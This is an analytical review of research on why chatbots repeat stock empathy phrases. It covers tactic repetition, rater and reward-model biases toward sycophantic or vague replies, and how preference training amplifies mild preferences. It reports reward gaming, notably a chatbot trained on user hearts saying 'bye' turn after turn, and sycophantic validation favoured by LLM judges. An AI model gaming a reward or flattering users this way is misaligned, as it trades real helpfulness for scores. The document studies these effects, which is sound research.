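The dissertation gives the number of tactics per turn for the human supporters and for two small Qwen3 models that Zhan later used in training experiments. These are the figures for the models before that training:

| Supporter | Words per turn | Tactics per turn | Stickiness expected by chance | Stickiness observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
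| People | 20.6 | 1.97 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0 | 4.49 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.0 | 4.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

People exceeded chance by 0.07, the smaller model by 0.06, and the larger model by about 0.10. So the greater number of tactics in longer replies could explain all of the gap between people and the smaller model, and about nine-tenths of the gap for the larger one.

The same is true across the rest of the table's 22 rows of model results. Some models only received different prompts, while others were trained on a quality reward, either alone or with an added reward for novelty. Their stickiness ranged from 0.38 to 0.86, but it was always within 0.11 of the number of tactics divided by ten.

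In the test behind these scores, the model wrote a reply at each point of a human conversation and never saw its own earlier replies. The appendix examples compare each reply with the *human* turn before it. If Zhan scored the whole table this way, the 0.51 for the smaller model means about half of the tactics a person had just used also appeared in the model's reply. Replies with four or five tactics can evidently reach a stickiness of 0.5 without the model repeating itself.

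This matters for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which scored 0.50 to 0.56. If they also used about 4.5 tactics per turn, chance would account for nearly nine-tenths of the gap between people and GPT-4, and all of the gap for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The 4.5 figure comes from the Qwen3 models, so chance would explain less of the gap if the older models used fewer tactics.

Chance repetition is higher still when some tactics are much more common than others. The models in Zhan's corpus gave advice in 64–89% of turns and information in 63–80%. A hypothetical supporter who uses two tactics in 80% of turns and the other eight in 20% each averages 3.2 tactics per turn, so the simple formula predicts a stickiness of 0.32. But on average, half of the tactics in a turn are the two common ones, which recur in the next turn 80% of the time, and the other half recur 20% of the time. If all the tactics are pooled,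 the expected stickiness is 0.50, even though this supporter chooses tactics without regard to the previous turn. Human supporters also used some tactics more than others (they asked questions in 42% of turns), but the same correction raises their baseline only slightly.

Zhan compared how often a tactic appears after a turn that contained it with how often it appears after a turn that did not. If the previous turn made no difference, the two rates would be equal. They were fairly close for people, but Zhan calls the gap for the models "dramatic", so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the models' repetition.

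Differences between conversations could still produce this gap. One user might ask for practical help throughout and get advice every time, while another only wants to vent and never gets any. Advice would then tend to follow advice, even if no reply influenced the next.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) found this problem in a study of how often users check or challenge what a chatbot tells them. Users did so in 28.7% of exchanges overall, but in more than 70% in the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations. Such differences between conversations explained most of the apparent tendency for one challenge to follow another. The order of turns added only about 3 to 8 percentage points, depending on the method and the length of the conversations.

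Shuffling the supporter's turns within each conversation and recalculating stickiness could separate the explanations. If the score hardly changed, the model would have a fixed repertoire for that conversation, whereas a drop would mean that each reply depends on the one before.

The cause of the repetition may not matter to someone reading the replies, because they get the same kind of reassurance either way. Zhan found that users were somewhat less willing to return after stickier conversations. But the cause does affect how to interpret the result. The data show that these models use much the same tactics in every turn, but give weaker support to the idea that using a tactic once makes a model keep using it.

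### Limits of the human comparison

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 date from 2022 and 2023, several generations before current models. GPT-3.5 supplied about three-quarters of the pairs of model turns, so the result is mostly about one old model, though the other two behaved similarly.

The human and model conversations also differ in more than who gives the support. WildChat and SENSE-7 contain messages from real users. Zhan calls the other collection "human–human", but several of its conversations open with exactly the same sentences, such as "So, I just lost my job today." We would expect this if a chatbot played the person in distress, as in Kumar and colleagues' larger experiment. Using a few standard scenarios would make the conversations more alike, which might be why a tactic's presence in one human supporter's turn did little to predict its presence in the next.

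How much a model repeats itself can depend on its conversation partner. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026) tested AI research assistants with simulated scientists. The assistant's self-repetition was 8% with one scientist and 16% with another. Researchers could attribute the whole difference in stickiness between models and people to the supporter only if both supported the same recipients.

The tagger may also perform differently on the two groups. It was trained on carefully written replies to Reddit posts, whereas the human supporters typed short chat messages. In one appendix example, a supporter tells someone who is nervous about seeing a doctor, "I am always an open ear", and in the next turn offers to come and sit on the couch with them. Both look like assistance by Zhan's definitions, but the tagger labeled neither as assistance, and the pair scored zero instead of 1/3. The tagger also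 missed questions that models asked in examples on the project page, such as "Would you like to talk more?", so models may ask questions in more than the 25–34% of turns that Zhan reports. The net effect of these errors is unknown.

A supporter who never uses a stock phrase can also have high stickiness. In the sample conversation about the lost promotion, the human supporter asks a question in each of three turns, including "Nepotism?" and a question about the race of the person who got the job, which gives a stickiness of 1. The model's three replies to the same messages average 0.75 when compared with one another, even though all three say "you're not alone in this".

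### Longer conversations and newer models

Stickiness compares only neighbouring turns, so it can miss a slow narrowing over a long conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) looked for this drift in six models, including Grok 4.1 and Qwen 3.5. All six offered counter-evidence much less often late in a conversation than early on. Claude Haiku's rate, for example, fell from 0.19 to 0.003. Other moves changed in different directions; elaboration became more common for GPT-4o mini and less common for Claude Haiku. These weren't support conversations, but they show that a model's habits in its opening replies may not last.

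Short tests can also hide differences between support systems. *EmoTrace* (2026) describes a system that records the emotions and strategies in earlier turns. The system did no better than its strongest competitor over three turns but outperformed it over five and eight. Two comparison models chose less accurately as the conversation went on, which the researchers attribute to errors carried forward in the text of earlier replies.

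A model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so earlier text can directly cause repetition. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested this in voice models that can listen and talk at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it had not appeared, then counted how often the model said it in the next 20 seconds. The more often they inserted it, the more often the model repeated it. A chatbot that has already written "you're not alone" might become more likely to write it again for the same reason, whatever raters think of the phrase.

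However, that mechanism can't explain the sample replies on the project page. The small model generated each reply there from a conversation history that contained the human supporter's turns instead of its own earlier replies. It kept producing "you're not alone in this" without any earlier use of its own to copy, so it must already have tended to use the phrase before the conversation began.

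## Why raters and reward models score the phrases highly

If training on ratings taught models to write "you're not alone in this", raters or reward models must have given higher scores to replies that contained such phrases. People rate model-written support highly, but it is much less clear that the stock phrases are the reason for those ratings, because most studies compare whole replies that differ in many ways.

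### Ratings of whole replies

Gueorguieva and colleagues asked 500 people to rate the 593 replies from their first study. Each person read four to eight replies, together with the Reddit posts that prompted them, and scored each reply from 1 to 5 for empathy and appropriateness. The raters didn't know who had written each reply.

| Writer | Average empathy rating | Words per reply | Tactics per reply | Tactics per 100 words |
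|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with psychology training | 3.71 | 234 | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.18 | 234 | 15.9 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 4.14 | 147 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 4.20 | 166 | 10.9 | 6.6 |

Other studies mostly agree. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a 2026 review by Ong and colleagues in which all 19 effect sizes favoured AI, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, that gap means a randomly chosen AI reply would outscore a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time. Howcroft and colleagues' 2025 review of medical studies found that AI scored higher in 13 of 15. The advantage comes from the text itself, since people rate a reply lower when told an AI wrote it.

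Llama 3.1 scored 0.43 points higher than the human writers with replies that averaged 87 fewer words, so its advantage didn't come from longer replies looking like more effort. Length may matter a little when raters compare one model's reply with another's. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 2,800 pairs of replies by GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 to the same points in emotional support conversations. Three people judged each pair. The replies they preferred averaged 76 words and the ones they rejected averaged 70, a small enough difference that other factors could explain much of the preference.

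The presence of paraphrasing can't explain much about the high ratings, because 91% of the human replies in the first study also contained it. The models used more tactics per 100 words than people did, and raters might take this density as a sign of attention, since nearly every sentence does something for the reader. The difference might also mean only that people spend more words on each piece of advice. Nobody has varied density while holding the rest of a reply constant.

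### The word "sorry"

In an older study, *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024) looked for individual words associated with high ratings. They first compared three models with a research assistant trained in psychology. The research assistant's replies to 15 posts averaged 3.41 for empathy, compared with 3.70 for Mistral and 4.09 for both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. The raters scored the models higher even though each rater read 42 or 48 replies, five-sixths of them by models, and so had some chance to notice that the models repeat themselves.

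The researchers then had the same three models reply to 120 posts and used a regression to predict each reply's empathy rating from about 200 common words and word pairs and 20 emojis. "Sorry", "really sorry" and "valid" all predicted higher ratings.

This is weak evidence that stock phrases raise ratings. With 220 features, about 11 would pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if none were related to ratings. "Day", "moment" and "environment" also passed, and the statistical evidence for "day" was stronger than for "sorry". Mistral had the lowest average rating, at 3.74 against 4.04 for GPT-4 Turbo and 4.02 for Llama 2, even though "sorry to hear" and "really sorry" were among the phrases that best distinguished its replies from the others. Its replies were also the shortest, so the apologies may not explain the low rating. Whether apologies go with higher or lower ratings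 evidently depends on what else differs between the replies.

Lee and colleagues came closer to an experiment by asking GPT-4 Turbo for replies with very high and very low empathy. The high-empathy replies scored 4.14, barely above the ordinary ones, while the low-empathy replies scored 2.21. But the low-empathy replies were dismissive as well as plain. In one, the model told a user who wanted to comfort a heartbroken colleague that "she'll get over it" and advised the user not to get too involved. Raters could have marked that reply down for bad advice as easily as for lack of sympathy.

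### What people choose when they compare replies

Reward models usually learn from comparisons instead of scores out of five, so preference datasets are more relevant to training. Cheng and colleagues found 1,404 requests for personal advice in three such datasets. The preferred replies contained emotional validation significantly more often than the rejected ones. The preferred replies were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, so the preference was for comfort more than for agreement.

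The preference seems mild. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) describe the differences in a later version of that analysis as small. The validation scorer is also broad. According to *FIGS* (2026), it flags any acknowledgement of feelings, including one that opens a correct and independent reply. That is a serious flaw in a test for sycophancy, but it matters less here because stock phrases are acknowledgements of feelings. Still, the scorer can't distinguish a stock acknowledgement from a specific one.

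Bhattacharjee and colleagues made their own measurements on three larger datasets. A language model scored each reply from 0, for strongly challenging what the user claimed, to 6, for explicitly validating it. The researchers then counted how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable of the two:

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Preferred reply less agreeable | More agreeable reply's share of wins, without ties |
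|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The HH-RLHF raters were crowd workers who chose between replies as if they had written the requests. The Chatbot Arena voters were real users of an open platform, so they were much closer to being the replies' actual recipients. Both groups favoured agreeable replies to the same degree, which counts a little against the idea that only people outside a conversation like such replies. However, both datasets are general-purpose, and validating a claim is different from validating a feeling, so the result may not hold for empathy phrases.

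The results also depended on whom the researchers asked and how, so there may be no single human preference for a reward model to learn. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries and worked on a project about differing values, annotators favoured the less agreeable reply by 2 points.

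Raters' own explanations don't settle why they score stock empathy phrases highly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), only 5.9% of raters' written reasons mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned sycophancy. But the researchers had told these raters to concentrate on substance, and a kind opening can sway raters who don't think to mention it.

Researchers can try to separate the reasons for raters' choices statistically, after the ratings are collected. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), researchers labelled 15,000 comparisons for 24 features and estimated how much each feature affected the choice. They warned that the estimates for explicit and implicit agreement with the user might be unreliable because the two features were so closely correlated. The effects of "I'm so sorry" and the careful paraphrase that often follows it could be just as hard to separate. Comparing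 replies that differ in only one respect avoids this problem.

### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They built counterfactual pairs, meaning two replies that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature. The procedure has three steps:

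1. GPT-4o answers a question.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the answer to exaggerate one feature, for example by making it vaguer.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the exaggerated version to take the feature out again.

The researchers compared the outputs of steps 2 and 3 and left out the original answer because rewriting can make unrequested changes, such as smoothing the grammar. Comparing a rewritten reply with the original would mix the effect of those changes with the effect of vagueness, whereas both of these outputs have been through the rewriter.

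Four reward models scored 100 pairs for each feature. Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared the same pairs, and so did three people per pair. The researchers summarised the results with two numbers:

skew = pairs where the model favours the exaggerated reply ÷ all pairs

miscalibration = pairs where the model disagrees with the human majority ÷ all pairs

Suppose the feature were a stock empathy phrase, and a reward model and a group of people compared five replies with and without it:

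| Pair | Change in reward score when the phrase is present | Reward model favours | Human majority favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | phrase | phrase |
| 2 | +0.3 | phrase | no phrase |
| 3 | +0.5 | phrase | no phrase |
| 4 | −0.2 | no phrase | phrase |
| 5 | +0.1 | phrase | no phrase |

The reward model scores the response with the phrase higher in four of the five pairs, so its skew is 80%. The human skew is 40%. The model's choice matches the human majority's only on pair 1, so its miscalibration is also 80%.

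Skew alone can mislead. If the reward model had favoured the phrase only in pairs 2 and 3, its skew would equal the human figure of 40%, but it would still disagree with people about four of the five pairs. Neither number reflects the size of the change, so a gain of 0.1 counts as much as a gain of 0.8, although the larger gain would influence training more.

### What the controlled pairs showed

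Stock phrases overlap with two of the five features, vagueness and sycophancy, because they are unspecific and validating. The reward models treated these two features differently.

The reward models scored the vaguer reply higher in about 61% of pairs, and disagreed with the human majority in more than half. Sycophancy was the feature that most resembled validation, and the models preferred sycophantic replies about as often as people did (about 50% of the time) or slightly less. The instruction for the sycophantic rewrites was to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language without going over the top, which is close to how a typical supportive reply opens.

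The LLM judges favoured the sycophantic reply in roughly 75–85% of pairs. This is the largest gap between machine and human preferences on anything like a caring phrase, and LLM judges are increasingly replacing human raters.

The reward models' miscalibration on sycophancy was 40.6%, but the human raters had hardly any shared preference for the models to match. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 74.1% for these pairs, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. That means only about 22% of the votes were unanimous, compared with the 25% expected from three people tossing coins.

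Votes on vagueness were much more consistent, with about 57% unanimous. But the three judges for those pairs were co-authors of the paper, because the questions required expertise. They knew what the study was testing, and other readers might have liked the broad answers better.

Across all five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. People tended slightly to choose against the exaggerated features, while the reward model tended to score them higher, even though it was trained on human choices.

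### How a reward model can learn what people don't want

Jargon shows how this could happen. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two replies contained jargon, raters had chosen that reply 54.4% of the time. In the controlled pairs, people chose the reply with more jargon only 20.9% of the time, but the reward models favoured it 47.5% of the time.

A plausible explanation is that jargon comes with expertise in ordinary replies, so raters put up with the jargon to get the expert answer. The training data records only which reply won, so a reward model can learn to score jargon highly as well. When the researchers separated jargon from expertise, people no longer wanted the jargon, but the reward models still scored it highly.

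A reward model could learn to score caring phrases highly even if raters ignore them. Suppose that careful replies with good advice often begin with "I'm so sorry you're going through this", while careless replies often don't. Raters who judged only the advice would still prefer replies with the phrase more often. A reward model trained on their ratings could then give a reply with poor advice a higher score for including the phrase. In that case, the common accusation that people reward empty sympathy would be misdirected, because the fault would lie more in what the reward model learned than in the raters.

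This argument by analogy has gaps. The people who judged the controlled pairs were not the ones who made the choices in the training data, so part of the difference could come from differences between the two groups. The sycophancy result also doesn't fit the pattern, since reward models and people had similar skews there.

The questions are an even bigger obstacle. Those used to study vagueness were about research on language processing, where a less specific answer is nearly always worse. Those used to study sycophancy were opinions, such as the suggestion that modern art is lazy. Someone who can't start a eulogy isn't seeking approval for an opinion, and may welcome a sentence that contains no information. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) points out that validating someone's emotions is hard to distinguish from endorsing their view of events by tone alone. A reward model may or may not score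 the two alike.

Other work on reward models makes it more plausible that they score stock phrases higher, though it doesn't measure this effect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that even state-of-the-art reward models have persistent biases, including sensitivity to the style of particular model families, which can favour familiar phrasing over real quality. Human raters may also prefer familiar phrasing, a tendency known as typicality bias. *RewardExplainer* (2026) reports six shortcuts found using altered replies, including redundant elaboration and polished language. A supportive reply that restates the problem at length in smooth prose would have both features.

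*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) splits a reward model's internal activity into many separate features and shows how each one contributes to the score. One feature that raises the score responds to guidance and encouragement, including a sentence ending in "Take care!" and an invitation to come back for a chat. But it also responds to a sentence about storytelling, and its small positive weight doesn't show how much a kind closing adds to the score of a whole reply.

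### What LLM judges are told to reward

An LLM judge scores replies partly by written criteria, called a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for various admirable qualities without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalized replies that "challenge the user's position". Under this rubric, a reply could earn credit for stock validation without saying anything more specific.

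The researchers screened 3,602 values for ones that would lead a judge to favour sycophantic replies. Emotional validation was the most common form of sycophancy among the top 50, appearing for 86% of them. Because the researchers were looking for such cases, this figure shows where judges tend to go wrong but doesn't measure how often developers use such rubrics.

Empathy researchers have written rubrics that do not score stock phrases highly. *RLVER* (2025) gives generic sympathy, such as "I'm sorry" or "I understand", the lowest mark, 1 out of 5. *PERM* (2026) gives 3 out of 5 to a reply that warmly validates the emotion but misses the need behind it, and calls this "safe but static". A model trained against either rubric would need more than stock phrases to get top marks.

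Even these rubrics can reward formulaic sentences. *RLVER* gives this example of a response worth 3 points: "It is completely normal to feel disappointed when your efforts go unnoticed." The sentence refers to the person's situation, but a model could reuse its pattern for any feeling and any event.

It is also uncertain how well judges follow such instructions. *Echo-N1* (2025) concluded that general-purpose language models are unreliable judges of empathy even with strong prompting, and instead trained reward models on human preferences. In its tests, Gemini agreed with people's choices 92% of the time on replies written by a different model, but did worse on the conversations that supplied the reward models' training data.

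### The experiment that is missing

Nobody appears to have published a direct test, in which researchers would add a stock empathy phrase to a reply, or remove one, and measure how the reward score changes. This would take little time or money, since many reward models are free to download and can score thousands of replies in an afternoon.

For the person whose brother isn't coming to the funeral, the test could put different openings in front of identical advice:

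| Version | Opening |
|---|---|
| Bare | None |
| Filler | "Thank you for writing. Here is an idea you could try." |
| Stock | "I'm so sorry you're going through this. You're not alone." |
| Specific | "You were counting on your brother, and now he isn't coming." |

The stock score minus the bare score gives the total effect of adding the phrase. Some of that effect may be a reward for length, so the stock score minus the filler score is more informative. The specific score minus the stock score shows how much more highly a reward model scores attention to this person's message.

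The formula that links reward scores to raters' choices converts these differences into predictions of how often raters would choose each version. If the stock opening adds 0.2 points, for example, the reward model predicts that raters would choose that version 55% of the time.

Researchers should also insert the same phrases into replies where they don't belong, such as a reply to someone who has just passed an exam. If "I'm so sorry you're going through this" raised the score there too, the reward model would be responding to the words regardless of what the user said. An inserted sentence can clash with what follows, so researchers should also delete the phrase from replies in which a model used it unprompted.

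People would then compare the same pairs. With 100 pairs per feature, as in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the margin of error on a skew near 50% is about 10 percentage points either way. A good chance of detecting a true preference of 55% would require nearly 800 pairs. The existing evidence suggests a mild preference, which a small study could easily miss.

If the stock opening scored no higher than filler, reward models would not favour the phrases, and something else in training would have to explain the habit. If it scored above filler but below the specific opening, reward models would be rewarding sympathy in general, and a model that used stock phrases would be getting less reward than it could. The case for reward hacking would be strongest if the stock opening scored at least as high as the specific one while people preferred the specific one. If raters also chose the stock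 opening, the reward model would have learned their preferences correctly, and the case would depend on whether the people who wrote the messages shared those preferences.

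## How training can turn a mild preference into a fixed habit

Raters seem to prefer validating replies only slightly. In the three large preference datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured, the more agreeable reply won at most 59% of the comparisons that had a winner. A preference that weak can still produce a habit that shows up in almost every reply, because preference training makes the winning reply much more common than its share of the votes.

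### From 60% to 99%

During optimisation, a developer wants the model to earn high scores without drifting far from where it started. The usual goal combines the two:

average reward − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable a reply has become, averaged over the replies that the trained model writes. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes drift.

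Each reply therefore has a net value: its reward, minus β times the logarithm of its rise in probability. If one reply has a higher net value than another, the model gains by writing it more often, but its net value falls as it becomes more common. The gains run out when every reply has the same net value, which happens when

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

- *x* is the person's message and *y* is a possible reply.
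- π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model writes *y* in answer to *x*.
- r(x,y) is the reward model's score for that reply.
- β is the price of drift, so a small β lets the model move a long way for a small gain in score.
- exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets.
- π*(y|x) is the probability of the reply in a perfectly trained model.
- ∝ means "proportional to". After the multiplication, dividing by the total makes the probabilities of all replies add up to 1.

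Suppose a model has two ways to open an otherwise identical reply. It uses a stock opening 60% of the time and a specific one 40% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer the stock opening. Under the standard formula that links scores to choices, a 60% preference means a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. The starting odds of the stock opening are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1, and training multiplies them by exp(0.405/β):

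| β | Odds multiplied by | New odds | Share of replies with the stock opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 86.5 to 1 | 99% |

Two raters in five chose the specific opening, but at β = 0.1 the model would use it about once in 87 replies.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) expresses the same result in terms of votes. If a share *p* of raters prefers reply *y* to the only alternative, the trained model's probability of writing *y* is proportional to π_ref(y) · p^(1/β). The paper gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises *p* to a power between 10 and 100. In its example, when 80% of raters prefer a reply, the trained model writes that reply 99.9999% of the time at β = 0.1.

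They also apply the result to synonyms, and expect a trained model to use one word nearly all the time even if people have no strong preference between the two. That is a little too general, because if raters split exactly evenly, the formula doesn't change the starting proportions. A very slight preference is enough, but only when the penalty for drifting from the original model (β) is very small. If 51% of raters prefer one of two equally common words, its share rises to 60% at β = 0.1 and to 98% at β = 0.01.

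Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this kind of training can distort preferences even when the reward model represents them perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call "preference collapse", the model virtually disregards the minority's choice. So a model could fill its replies with stock sympathy even if raters' preferences had been measured correctly.

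*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a model trained with a KL penalty can't collapse onto a single answer, because every reply the starting model could write keeps some probability. But the proof doesn't rule out a fixed habit, since that probability can be very small. A rate of one reply in 87 is consistent with the proof, and one in a million would be too.

The formula describes the end point of training, and developers may stop before reaching it. The meaning of β also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The 99% therefore illustrates how strong the effect can be, and is not an estimate for any particular chatbot.

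Whether the sharpening is bad depends on why raters disagreed. Slocum and colleagues point out that when disagreement is mostly random error, exaggerating the majority's choice works like a majority vote and can improve the model. Using the stock opening 99% of the time would be fine if the 40% who chose the specific opening were careless, but if they chose it because stock sympathy annoys them, the model would annoy them nearly every time.

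The formula amplifies a mild dislike just as strongly. If only 40% of raters preferred the stock opening, training at β = 0.1 would cut its share from 60% to less than 3%. A phrase that remains after a lot of preference training probably scores at least slightly higher than the alternatives, or regularly appears alongside something else that does.

### When raters like what is familiar

That small advantage could come from typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar wording. The main source for the idea is *Verbalized Sampling*, a 2025 paper by Zhang, Yu and colleagues. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), annotators tend to favour replies that are more probable under a base model, even among replies matched for correctness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly treats the loss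 of variety as partly a data problem that a better training algorithm alone wouldn't remove.

The bias can be written as a bonus inside the reward:

r(x,y) = quality(x,y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

The number α measures how much raters like typical text. Putting this reward into the formula for the trained model gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(quality(x,y)/β)

When two replies have equal quality, the last factor cancels, leaving the starting probability raised to a power greater than 1. This shifts probability from rare replies to common ones.

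If the same two openings, at 60% and 40%, are equally good, then with α = 0.1 the bonus gives the stock opening a reward advantage of only 0.04, so 51% of raters would choose it. The stock opening rises to 69% of replies at β = 0.1, where the power is 2, and to 99% at β = 0.01, where the power is 11. A study would need nearly 20,000 comparisons to have a good chance of telling a 51% preference from indifference, so a bias too small for most experiments to detect could still change a model's habits.

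This account of stock sympathy is plausible but rests on an extrapolation. Replies to a grieving person have no correct answer to match, and familiar wording might comfort people in ways that should count as quality. Typicality bias also amplifies only what is already typical, so it can't explain why condolences were common in the starting model.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that training that only maximises the average reward favours the more common of two equally good replies, even when raters are unbiased. Each reply receives a push equal to its current probability multiplied by its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the model's average.

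Imagine a model that writes a stock reply 60% of the time, an equally good specific reply 30% of the time, and a rude one 10% of the time. The good replies score 1 and the rude one scores 0, so the average is 0.9 and each good reply has an advantage of 0.1. But the stock reply gets a push of 0.06 and the specific one only 0.03, because the model samples the stock reply twice as often. The stock reply's lead grows, which increases its next push. Without the rude reply, both good replies would score exactly the average, and neither would become more likely.

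Sinha and colleagues describe the path that training would take with reward alone, so their argument doesn't contradict the formula with the KL penalty, under which equally scored replies keep their starting proportions. That formula gives the end point when the penalty is in force. How much their argument matters for a given chatbot depends on the penalty, which some developers leave out. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the last stage of training for Olmo 3 had none. Sinha and colleagues tested their ideas on grids, logic-style puzzles and molecule design, so nobody yet knows how large the effect is in conversation.

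### Training on preferences about counselling

*Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* reports the closest thing to a direct experiment. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues further trained two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, with a reward model called PsychoCounsel. Its developers had trained it on more than 36,000 pairs of replies from counselling dialogues. To choose the better reply in each pair, they scored language models' replies against seven principles that experts had designed and professional psychotherapists had validated.

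For each point in a conversation, the model wrote eight candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and training, with β set to 0.01, made the higher-scoring ones more probable. The researchers then had the trained models reply at 315 points in 50 other conversations, and an LLM judge scored the replies for empathy on a scale from 1 to 5.

One version of each model was trained on the quality score alone. Another also received a bonus for keeping its choice of words spread out, a method called R1-Zero-Div. The last column shows the number of tactics divided by ten, which is roughly the stickiness that choosing tactics at random would produce.

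| Model and training | Words per reply | Rated empathy | Tactics per reply | Stickiness | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, before | 70 | 3.60 | 4.49 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 1.7B, quality only | 199 | 4.42 | 6.43 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 1.7B, quality and word variety | 168 | 4.38 | 5.85 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 4B, before | 75 | 3.75 | 4.65 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 4B, quality only | 205 | 4.62 | 6.58 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
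| 4B, quality and word variety | 149 | 4.58 | 5.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Training on quality alone raised both empathy and repetition. This initially seems to match what critics of preference training would predict, which is that replies score better individually but become more alike over a conversation.

But the replies also grew from about 70 words to about 200, which explains most of the rise in stickiness. Longer replies contained more of the ten tactics, so they overlapped more by chance. The excess over chance fell from 0.06 to 0.01 in the smaller model and from 0.10 to 0.01 in the larger one. There is no sign that the models became more inclined to repeat a tactic because they had just used it.

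The length of the replies probably reflects the reward. The researchers tried to prevent rambling by scaling down the reward for any reply over 200 tokens. A 200-word reply usually has more than 200 tokens, so the trained models settled on lengths that were already penalized. Longer replies must have scored well enough to offset the penalty.

Length doesn't force a model to repeat its tactics, however. The researchers trained another version with the same quality score plus a reward for changing tactics between turns. Its replies were still about 170 words long, but stickiness was 0.51 in the smaller model and 0.42 in the larger one. Spreading out the choice of words reduced stickiness much less. The smaller model was almost as sticky as with quality training alone. The larger model was less sticky, but its replies were also 56 words shorter.

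Length also complicates the empathy scores, because a judge that looks for validation, paraphrasing and questions will find more of them in 200 words than in 70. The human supporters in the same conversations wrote about 21 words per turn and scored only 2.90. But length can't fully explain the scores. When the researchers merely described the ten tactics in the smaller model's instructions, its rating rose from 3.60 to 3.90 while its replies became slightly shorter. The larger model scored almost the same with 149 words as with 205.

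The training also made the models depart from part of the usual template. The judge's score for encouraging the person to say more rose from 1.55 to 4.56 in the smaller model and from 1.64 to 4.85 in the larger one, mostly because the models asked questions, which ordinary model replies seldom contain. These experts evidently valued curiosity, and what a model learns depends on what its raters or experts value.

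The experiment provides less evidence about stock phrases, because nobody counted them. In one sample conversation, a person burnt out by a promotion says that talks with their spouse often turn to logistics. Before training, the smaller model's reply contained "You're not alone in this" twice. After training on quality, the phrase appeared once, but the reply also added "your journey is valid", "You're doing better than you think" and "Let's honor that together." The human supporter had suggested that they keep talking and work out what the person needed.

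That sample also shows a limit of the design. Qwen3's developers had already trained both models to act as assistants, so the stock phrase was there before the experiment began. Further preference training may have added more such phrases, but the results can't show where they came from. The results also don't show reward hacking, since a judge separate from the reward model scored the trained replies higher too. The judge's scores offer only limited reassurance, because its instructions gave "It's completely normal to feel discouraged" as an example of good validation, so it couldn't reliably penalise stock phrases.

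### Goodbyes and affirmations

Training has clearly inflated a social phrase in at least one large, well-measured case. The phrase was "bye".

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on its users' reactions. Users could add a heart to a reply, but did so for only about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained versions of the chatbot that gave this model's score different weights alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million real prompts.

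| Weight on the heart score | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People often left a heart at the end of a conversation, which is also when a chatbot says goodbye. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The reward model learned the association, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. With the highest weight, it sometimes said "bye" turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. One high-scoring reply to a greeting was that it had been nice chatting. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

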